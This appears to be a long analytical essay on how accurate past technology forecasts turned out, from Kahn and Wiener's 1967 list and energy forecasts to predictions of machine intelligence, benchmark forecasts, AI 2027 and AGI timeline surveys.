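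Luke Muehlhauser studied past forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far it could trust forecasts ten or more years ahead. He found that the people who made such forecasts hardly ever gave probabilities. It was also hard to judge how difficult their forecasts had been, because nobody had asked ordinary educated people the same questions at the time or worked out what extending past trends would have predicted. Without such comparisons, a forecaster could have a good record just from making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will still exceed 5 billion in ten years. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since as far as he could tell, nobody who wrote or funded even the most prominent studies ever went back to check the forecasts.

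The forecasts we remember are also a biased sample. People cite a few old forecasts that now look brilliant to argue that technology is predictable, or a few that were badly wrong to argue that it isn't. Hardly anyone remembers a dull forecast that turned out roughly right. A useful review therefore has to grade every forecast on a complete list compiled before the results were known.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

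In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each innovation on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?" (short for "What were they thinking?"). Albright counted an innovation as a success if its average rating was "Okay" or better.

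*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45 of the 100 technology forecasts succeeded. The four best forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, direct satellite broadcasting and the widespread use of computers in business. The four worst included excavation with nuclear explosives and two forecasts of human hibernation.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these opinions. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected at least 90 of the 100 innovations to happen. Their wording is loose, but he supports his reading with their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they gave a chance of between one in six and five in six. This implies that they thought the items on the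 main list had a chance of more than five in six.

If we assign a probability of 90 per cent to every item on the main list, Kahn and Wiener's Brier score is 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by assigning 50 per cent to each. But overconfidence may explain most of that poor score. We can't tell whether 45 successes out of 100 was a good result, because nobody asked other informed people in 1967 what they expected.

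The forecasts about computers and communication did much better than the rest, with about 80 per cent correct. Albright attributes this to sustained trends in the underlying technologies. As components became more capable and cheaper, more people could afford to experiment with them, and their inventions kept the trends going. He proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but other samples show a similar advantage for computing. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, though they couldn't tell why from their data.

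An earlier review, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), also found that fewer than half of the predictions it examined, all made by Americans, had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts in a field predicted its future no better than other people did.

### Three writers who were famous for something else

Professional futurists may attract attention because of a few lucky hits. To avoid this, Holden Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy with a colleague, chose people who had become famous for their fiction. As Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, describes, he commissioned Arb Research to grade the predictions that Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein made in their non-fiction. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of everything the three had written outside fiction, and looked for predictions that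 had something to do with technology. These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead:

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct, ignoring ambiguous ones (%) | Same, difficult predictions only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44 | 48 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47 | 58 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32 | 6 |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also predicted that land vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. One of Heinlein's correct predictions was that people would not have time travel.

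If the ambiguous cases count as failures, the success rates fall to 35, 40 and 28 per cent. Most of the predictions also had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The last column is odd because Asimov and Clarke apparently did better on the difficult predictions. The samples are small, with 21 difficult predictions for Asimov and 24 for Clarke. The people who rated the difficulty also knew how the world had turned out, which makes it hard to judge how surprising the pocket telephone would have seemed in 1964.

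Karnofsky had argued elsewhere that people should take certain long-range forecasts seriously, so he had a reason to hope that past forecasters had a respectable record. He admits that there is no clear standard for calling a record good or bad. His most useful point is that past forecasters could be badly overconfident and still be informative. A person who makes bold, detailed predictions and gets 45 per cent of them right is worth listening to, as long as we don't accept her claims of certainty.

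### Too cheap to meter

In a 1954 speech to science writers, Lewis Strauss, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that the next generation would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter" at home (quoted on the website All Our Yesterdays). Sam Altman borrowed the phrase "too cheap to meter" from this prediction, which is perhaps the best-known failed forecast about energy. In rarely quoted parts of the speech, Strauss also predicted that famine would be known only from history, that people would travel with little danger and at great speed, and that they would live far longer. According to the Atlantic Council, much of this had come true by 2018.

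*Too Cheap to Meter*, Wellock's history of the phrase for the US nuclear regulator, reports that the chairman of a nuclear industry association claimed in 2003 that Strauss's forecast was about fusion, the joining of light atoms. Commercial reactors use fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Strauss did know about the government's secret fusion research, but he used the phrase on other occasions when he was clearly talking about fission plants, according to This Day in Quotes' *Too cheap to meter*. Wellock concludes that Strauss was predicting a fission utopia but speaking only for himself. Strauss had told the science writers that a serious government body shouldn't indulge in predictions, but that he would venture a few as an individual.

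Strauss's forecast that electricity would be "too cheap to meter" failed whether he meant fission or fusion. His audience's children are now old, and no fusion plant has sold them any electricity. The forecast also failed if he meant that electricity would be unmetered but not free, because homes still have meters. Nuclear fuel is cheap and nuclear plants are expensive, so a utility might have charged each home a fixed connection fee for unlimited use, as many telephone companies now do with calls.

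Construction turned out to be the main problem. According to Congressional Budget Office figures published in 2008, 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost an average of about three times their original estimates to build. More recently, two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than $30 billion, up from an early estimate of about $14 billion, and started up seven years late. In 2024 the bank Lazard put the cost of electricity from a new American nuclear plant at 14 to 22 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American homes were paying for electricity from all sources, including delivery. Old plants can produce electricity much more cheaply because most of their construction is already paid for.

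Forecasters made similar mistakes about the growth of nuclear power. One of Muehlhauser's examples is a 1967 forecast that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow a hundredfold, from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. The starting figure is so low that it must refer to nuclear plants. In 2000, the six countries that had made up the Community in 1967 had about 90,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity, a large increase but only about a quarter of the forecast.

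### The forecasts that solar power kept beating

With solar power, the experts were too pessimistic. Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford collected 2,905 projections, made with the large economic models that inform climate policy, of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6 per cent a year, and the most optimistic was below 6 per cent. The actual fall was about 15 per cent a year. Over ten years the differences compound:

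| | Annual fall in cost (%) | Cost in 2020, if 2010 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6 | 77 |
| Upper limit of all the projections | 6 | 54 |
| What happened | 15 | 20 |

Official forecasts of solar panel installations did no better. The International Energy Agency's main scenarios repeatedly showed little or no growth in yearly installations, but installations rose from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to about 140 in 2020. The scenarios assumed stated policies, and governments then adopted more generous ones, so the higher installations don't show that the forecasts were false. But the agency updated its scenarios every year and they were still repeatedly too low, whereas an unbiased method would sometimes have been too high.

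Strauss and the solar forecasters erred in opposite directions, but they also had very different information. When Strauss spoke, work on the first full-scale American nuclear power plant had only just begun, so he had no record of costs to extrapolate. By 2010 there were more than thirty years of prices for solar panels, which had fallen by roughly 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number ever made. A forecaster who simply extrapolated that trend would have done better than the 2,905 projections.

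### Experts against trend lines

Two cases chosen for their contrast can't show that trend lines usually beat experts. Béla Nagy and three colleagues ran a broader test in 2013, using cost and production records for 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronics and energy. They hid the later part of each record, used various formulas to predict it from the earlier part, and measured the errors.

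Under Wright's law, one of the formulas, cost falls by a fixed percentage with every doubling of cumulative production. If the percentage is 20, each doubling multiplies the cost by 0.8, so ten doublings reduce it to about 11 per cent of the original. Under a version of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. The two formulas predict the same costs when cumulative production grows at a constant percentage rate. For example, if cumulative production doubles every two years, a fall of 20 per cent per doubling is a fall of about 10.6 per cent a year.

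Wright's law predicted best, but Moore's law was almost as good because production of most of the technologies had grown at a fairly steady rate. Nagy and his colleagues measured each error as the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs. They found that the square root of the error typically grew by 0.025 for each extra year of forecast, so errors grew faster the further ahead the forecasts reached.

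In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues compared such formulas with experts' forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies. They used the formulas to generate forecasts from the data available when the experts made theirs, then checked both against costs in 2019. The formulas did better overall, but both the formulas and the experts underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues think new policies and markets had changed the energy industry in ways that couldn't be seen in past data.

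These comparisons favour trend lines, but they test them under easy conditions. Collections like Nagy's include only technologies with years of recorded prices, which leaves out products that failed early. Using Wright's law for a real forecast also requires predicting how much people will produce, and an error there carries over to the predicted cost. Experts can at least attempt questions that a price trend can't help with, such as whether a city will allow solar panels on its roofs.

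### From a working invention to a visible effect

Wise found that Americans between 1890 and 1940 predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than they predicted the technology itself. The electric motor shows why effects are hard to time. According to a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, American companies began to sell electricity from central power stations in the early 1880s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. That share took about another twenty years to pass one half, and manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s.

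The reason was largely the design of the factories. A steam engine drove one long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Early adopters often replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines to suit the work, build lighter single-storey factories, and stop one machine for repair without stopping the rest. But few owners would pull down a sound multi-storey building for these gains, and engineers needed time to learn how to design the new factories. David estimated that the spread of these motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

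David was responding to the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American productivity growth later rose, from about 1.5 per cent a year to well over 2.5 per cent for around a decade from the mid-1990s, and many economists attribute much of the increase to computers. This fits David's account, but two examples don't establish a standard delay. A technology that needed no new buildings might spread faster.

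A forecaster in 1890 could have been right that electric motors would transform factories and still have lost money betting on a factory boom in 1900. Forecasts of a technology and of its effects need separate resolution criteria, because the technology can arrive decades before the effects.

### Which kinds of forecast did best

The largest studies of what makes technology forecasts accurate came from a consultancy now called BryceTech. In a study for the US defence department, Fye and colleagues coded nine attributes of about 300 forecasts. Only two made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Carie Mullins of BryceTech then extended the sample. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology*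 (2026) reports that her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Forecasts based on numerical trends and those with short horizons were again more accurate.

Mullins did a third study at Muehlhauser's request, covering only forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to space travel. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) counts a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Of the 435 forecasts her team could check, 152 (35 per cent) succeeded. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

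| Method | Forecasts | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating numerical trends | 80 | 48 |
| Describing trends in words | 37 | 41 |
| Computer or mathematical models | 109 | 38 |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30 |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16 |

The ranking is less clear than it looks. Nearly all the expert forecasts come from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, so we can't tell whether their results reflect the method or that report. The report predicted some things that already existed, including a light personal rocket weapon for 1984, although soldiers had carried bazookas since 1942. The forecasts based on numerical trends come from only three documents, whose success rates were 68, 43 and 20 per cent. Without the best of these, a NASA study, the method's rate drops to about 37 per cent, no better than that of the models.

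The experts' success rate was a little below the 21 per cent that Mullins estimates for random guessing, although she concludes that every method beat guessing. She tested whether the data refuted the assumption that a method is at least as good as guessing. The experts' rate was too close to 21 per cent to refute it, but that isn't evidence that they did better than guessing. Muehlhauser also writes that he doesn't find the study's model of random guessing convincing.

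The study's success rates were similar at all horizons, at 34 per cent for ten-year forecasts, 33 per cent for those of 11 to 20 years, and 36 per cent for longer ones. This seems to contradict the earlier finding about horizons, but the study allowed a ten-year forecast to be out by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. Similar success rates therefore imply larger errors at longer horizons. The sample also contains no forecasts shorter than ten years, where one would expect a short horizon to help most.

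Mullins's 2018 study gives less support to another of Fye and colleagues' findings, that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and numerical methods at predicting when. For this comparison, Mullins excluded 12 forecasts whose dates were more than 23 years out. Among the rest, only 19 of the 58 events that experts predicted had happened, compared with 52 of the 78 that forecasters had extrapolated from numbers. Mullins also reports, as Fye and colleagues did, that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. But she could calculate an error in years only for events that had happened. If a predicted machine still doesn't exist long after its predicted date, the forecast was too early by an unknown amount, and leaving it out makes forecasters look less optimistic than they were.

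Nagy's 62 technologies and the first two BryceTech studies therefore support short-range forecasts from measured trends better than the third study does. But their samples exclude every forecast too vague to grade, and the trends worked best for costs and other quantities that people had recorded for years. Mullins found no pattern when she tried to predict a long-range forecast's accuracy from its method, subject, horizon and origin together. A forecast that continues a measured trend deserves more weight, but it still has a large chance of being wrong.

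## How forecasts of machine intelligence turned out

People have forecast machine intelligence for more than seventy years. Many of these forecasts gave a date and something close to a clear test of whether they had come true, so we can grade them. The famous early forecasts were much too optimistic. Since about 2021, forecasters have more often underestimated progress, at least on test scores.

### What the pioneers expected

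Turing made two forecasts for about the year 2000 in the paper that introduced the imitation game. One was that computers would play the game so well that "an average interrogator will not have more than 70 per cent ..." of identifying them correctly after five minutes. No program was known to have done this by 2000. In 2014 the organisers of a contest at the Royal Society in London announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had convinced a third of its judges. If that counts, Turing was wrong by 14 years, and his forecast succeeds under Mullins's rule, which allows an error of 30 per cent of the forecast's length. Critics objected that people forgive odd answers from a foreign child. If the critics are right, the best candidate for the first program to fulfil the forecast is GPT-4 in 2023, more than twenty years late.

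Turing's threshold is also easier to reach than it seems. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the interrogators recruited online correctly identified ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, as a machine 73 per cent of the time. That is within three points of the 70 per cent Turing had forecast for 2000.

Turing also forecast that by the end of the twentieth century one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". Feser's essay alone shows that this is still false in 2026.

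Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, made four predictions in a speech in 1957, which they published the next year. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their reasons. One computer was designing small electric motors from customers' specifications, another played a fair game of checkers, and a third composed music. Given these results and the speed of research, they expected the following within ten years:

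| Prediction | By 1968 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition" | No | Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | No | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Doubtful | Disputed |
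| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about them | No | No |

Simon and Newell got at most one of their four predictions right. Chess took about forty years, and so did the theorem, if the Robbins conjecture is important enough to count. They had no measured trend to extrapolate, only a few first successes, and success at checkers was a poor guide to chess. Claude Shannon had estimated that the complete tree of chess games has about 10¹²⁰ nodes, too many for any computer to examine (Wall, *Computer Chess Timeline*, 2020). Wall also mentions 1948 advertising for UNIVAC, a computer that supposedly played chess so perfectly that no human could beat it.

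In a 1965 book on automation, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". This was false in 1985 and still is, since even the best AI systems fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". He didn't say how long a generation is or how to count compartments. On any reasonable reading, the deadline was in the 1990s, when machines could play chess but couldn't discuss a children's story, so the forecast was false.

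*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) also treats the 1955 Dartmouth proposal as a forecast. Minsky and his co-authors expected that a carefully chosen group working together for a summer would make a significant advance on at least one of the proposal's problems. The best program discussed at the workshop proved theorems in logic, but Newell and Simon had written it before they came.

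### The sceptics

In a scathing 1965 report on AI for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus observed that no program could play even amateur chess. Two years later, a program called Mac Hack beat him, to the delight of AI researchers. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing existing programs, not making a forecast, and he was right. He was also right to doubt that a computer would be champion by 1968. But he argued more generally that strong players grasp the whole position at once, and that programs that search through possible moves would be overwhelmed by the number of them. If that argument implies a forecast, it is that such programs would stay well below the champion. Deep Blue later beat the world champion by searching about 200 million positions a second.

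In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 but lost to a computer in 1989.

Sceptics who forecast further ahead did worse. In 1979 the writer Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence and so would do more than play chess, but Deep Blue could only play chess. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took 19 years.

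*2025 in AI predictions* records Gary Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the ten Marcus-Brundage tasks by the end of 2025. The forecast seems to have come true, since Marcus later said he knew of no AI that had solved any of them, though he was grading his own prediction.

These sceptics are famous because they were strikingly right or wrong, so we can't infer from them how often sceptics in general are right. Levy's and Marcus's predictions were easier to get right than Hut's, because most tasks that machines can't do this year will still be beyond them next year.

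### Ninety-five dates

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) assembled 95 forecasts of when someone would create AI and found that experts contradicted one another. The experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier forecasts that had already failed. Both experts and non-experts most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

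Forecasters writing in different decades tended to predict that machine intelligence was roughly twenty years away. This is suspicious because if they had been tracking real progress, someone in 1970 and someone in 2010 should have named roughly the same year. A date twenty years away is close enough to interest an audience and far enough off that nobody will soon ask the forecaster to explain why the prediction failed.

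The main criticism of the data is that people who announce a date in public aren't typical. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, surveyed computer scientists, and most correctly predicted that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. His survey had about ten times as many respondents as there are known public forecasts from before 1980, but it seems to count as a single item in Armstrong and Sotala's database. If every respondent had counted separately, the early forecasts would look much less optimistic.

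The comparison with failed forecasts has a similar problem. A forecast could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so a 1970 forecast that AI would arrive in 2030 can't be among the failures. Looking only at the failures therefore makes past forecasters seem more rash than they were.

The database supports the claim that a forecaster's expertise was no reason to trust the date they gave. But it doesn't show that a forecast of 15 to 25 years away is always wrong. In 2012 that meant 2027 to 2037, and many forecasters in 2026 name dates in that range.

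### When forecasters were too cautious

MATH is a benchmark of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned the forecasting company Hypermind to predict the best score on it, which was then about 7 per cent. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022 and 52 per cent by June 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much. The score in June 2022 was 50.3 per cent, so nearly all the progress they had expected over four years took less than one. A comment on Mantic's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* cites Steinhardt's review of the forecasts as evidence for faster progress on the Olympiad too.

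In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in a relevant subject, and others were "superforecasters", who have excellent records on short-range questions. The superforecasters put the probability of AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and the experts put it at 8.6 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score on this question is 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

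One bad miss doesn't show that someone forecasts badly in general. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers, on subjects including nuclear weapons and renewable energy as well as AI. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on these questions overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Expertise again made little difference, although this time the event came earlier than both groups expected.

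The institute also runs a standing panel of experts. The panel's median forecast was that AI systems would score 14 per cent on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, but they reached 33 per cent.

However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters overestimated benchmark progress in 2025, though Epoch AI doesn't think this should change the views of forecasters as a whole by much. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 had tended to give higher forecasts for FrontierMath. But as Epoch AI points out, someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think they are weak evidence of how close human-level AI is.

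Individual forecasters overshot by more. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a researcher's 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize, in 2025. None did, but proposed proofs of two of the problems, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, appeared in 2026. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had asked its panel how likely the same thing was by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts gave it 81 per cent and another quarter only 30. If either proof holds up, and if work done partly by people counts, the researcher was about a year too early and many of the experts were far too cautious.

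### Grading AI 2027

The most closely graded recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. Kokotajlo had written a similar essay in 2021 about what 2026 would look like. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* grades that essay as almost entirely correct. It also lists misses. AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025, American limits on chip exports also came earlier than predicted, and the expected rise in AI propaganda didn't happen. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral grader.

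In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the first nine months of its own new scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on the predicted quantities was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The project later said that the figure was "more like 75%". At 65 per cent, a year of the scenario would take about eighteen and a half months. In the scenario, an AI outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. That would happen in about March 2028 at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, or about November 2027 at 75 per cent.

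The average combines very different results. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the authors says that AI companies' revenue is ahead of the scenario, and that a very low grade for how much AI speeds up programmers came mostly from the authors lowering their estimate of the initial speed-up. A grade that depends on re-estimating the past is less reliable than one based on a recorded score.

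It is also a little unfair to grade the scenario as a central forecast. Most of its authors thought its dates were close to the most likely ones, but their median estimates were later because many more things could delay progress than speed it up.

By November 2026 a different comparison put the world ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic estimated that the company's progress on well-specified tests was about twice as fast as before, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). They guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80 per cent of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this is five months ahead of the scenario.

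The result surprised well-informed people. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. But outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material could have helped competitors. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said the exact amount was hard to determine.

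Naam found that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon on real work has grown slowly, and he objects that it is falling ever further behind the scenario. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests how he and METR could both be right. It estimates that systems have a time horizon about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks; the author had expected about 4 times. It also estimates that the horizon on tasks picked at random inside AI companies is a third to a half of METR's. If these estimates are right, the horizon on easily checked tasks is 40 to 60 times as long as on ordinary work. But Naam thinks the shortfall on ordinary work is growing quickly, and Redwood doesn't.

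The *AI 2027* forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. Their "automated coder" milestone is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for it from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added revenue and the speed-up of programmers to the forecasting methods, because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, but this changed the dates only slightly. After METR's report, everyone who wrote the November update thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Until then Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a forecast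 that one redacted report can move this far isn't very stable.

### How the wording sets the date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (January 2024) reports an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Each respondent answered a question about one of two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that, for any occupation, people could build machines to carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers. Both milestones depend on what is feasible, whether or not firms adopt it.

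The combined forecasts put a 50 per cent chance on high-level machine intelligence, when machines can do every task, by 2047, and on full automation, when machines can do every occupation, by 2116. The 69-year gap is inconsistent, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

The newest survey in the series has the same gap. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 from answers given in December 2024, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes them. The dates are now 2042 for the question about "every task" and 2098 for the one about occupations, and the researchers who ran the survey say the reason for the difference is unclear. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of things a computer might do, while "occupation" makes them think of nurses and plumbers. About 10 per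 cent of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

Some of the precision also comes from the analysis. Each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each set and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgment. Suppose someone gives a 6 per cent chance within 10 years, 11 per cent within 20 and 25 per cent within 50. A constant yearly chance fits all three answers, and the cumulative chance then reaches 50 per cent after about 120 years. If the yearly chance halves after year 50, it takes about 190 years. Both curves fit the answers equally well, so a date like 2116 may depend heavily on which curve the analysts choose.

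Researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence has moved earlier with each survey, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059, 2047 and now 2042, whereas in Armstrong and Sotala's cluster the date moved later as time passed. If forecasts are unbiased, revisions should move the date later about as often as earlier. Three moves in the same direction are slight evidence that researchers' forecast dates were too late, though each survey had different respondents.

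Other groups have other definitions:

| What has to exist | Who was asked, and when | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus's "weakly general" AI | About 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| AI at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 103 researchers, October 2026 | 2029 to 2031 |
| Metaculus's "first general" AI | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | October 2032 |
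| Machines better and cheaper at every task | 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | 2098 |

The second row comes from Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on a small online poll. Of the respondents, 22.3 per cent said AGI already exists, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent expected it in three to five years, which puts the median answer in the three-to-five-year range. The panel's dates, from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

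The rows differ in who answered as well as in the wording, so we can't attribute the whole spread to definitions. Only AI Impacts' two questions went to the same population at the same time. The difference in their wording changed the forecast by more than half a century, so a forecast date is hard to interpret without its definition.

Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts, defines weakly general AI as a single system that can pass four tests. It must pass a typed Turing test of the kind required for the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest. It must score at least 90 per cent on a hard set of Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to. It must also match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American school exam, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all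 24 rooms of the first level in less than 100 hours of play.

As quoted by Longterm Wiki, the stricter question requires a machine to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it and can send it images and audio. It also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and high scores on a broad test of knowledge and a programming benchmark. The forecast date for the first general AI therefore depends partly on when robots will be dexterous enough to build the car. LeCun would approve of including physical skill, but a different question would be more useful to someone worried about office jobs.

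### Two forecasts without a verdict

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules, and the Long Now Foundation administers the bet. In each trial, each of three judges interviews the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and it must also rank at least as human as two of the three people in the judges' rankings. Mantic's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes a rule that a session requires at least three trials, which means at least 72 hours of interviews.

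Jones and Bergen's games were too short and casual to settle the bet, but a session held under the bet's rules would. One trader quoted in Mantic's *AGI When?* expects the test to be held no earlier than 2029 and thinks Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the rules, because nobody will ever train an AI to lie enough to pass. Jones and Bergen's results with persona prompts suggest that such training may not be necessary, but fooling a determined judge for two hours is much harder than fooling a casual one for fifteen minutes. Other traders say that a model might fail by being obviously cleverer than a person, or that Kapor might simply concede.

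In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave Kurzweil's side an 85 per cent chance, according to a copy of the question by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. A few months earlier, traders on a prediction market had given it 60 per cent, but that market pays out for Kurzweil only if the foundation declares him the winner. Metaculus forecasters gave much lower odds on what sounds like nearly the same event, a "long, informed, adversarial Turing test", in a question listed beside Barnett's. Their median date was May 2029, with a quarter of the probability after October 2033, which implies only a little over 50 per cent by the end of 2029.

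Metaculus's question on weakly general AI remains unresolved for other reasons. In February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick said that AI had met three of the four conditions, leaving only the Atari game. But he credited each to a different model: the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. The question requires a single system that meets all four conditions and can, for example, explain its answers. It also limits how many SAT exams the system may have seen in training, which outsiders can hardly check for a commercial model.

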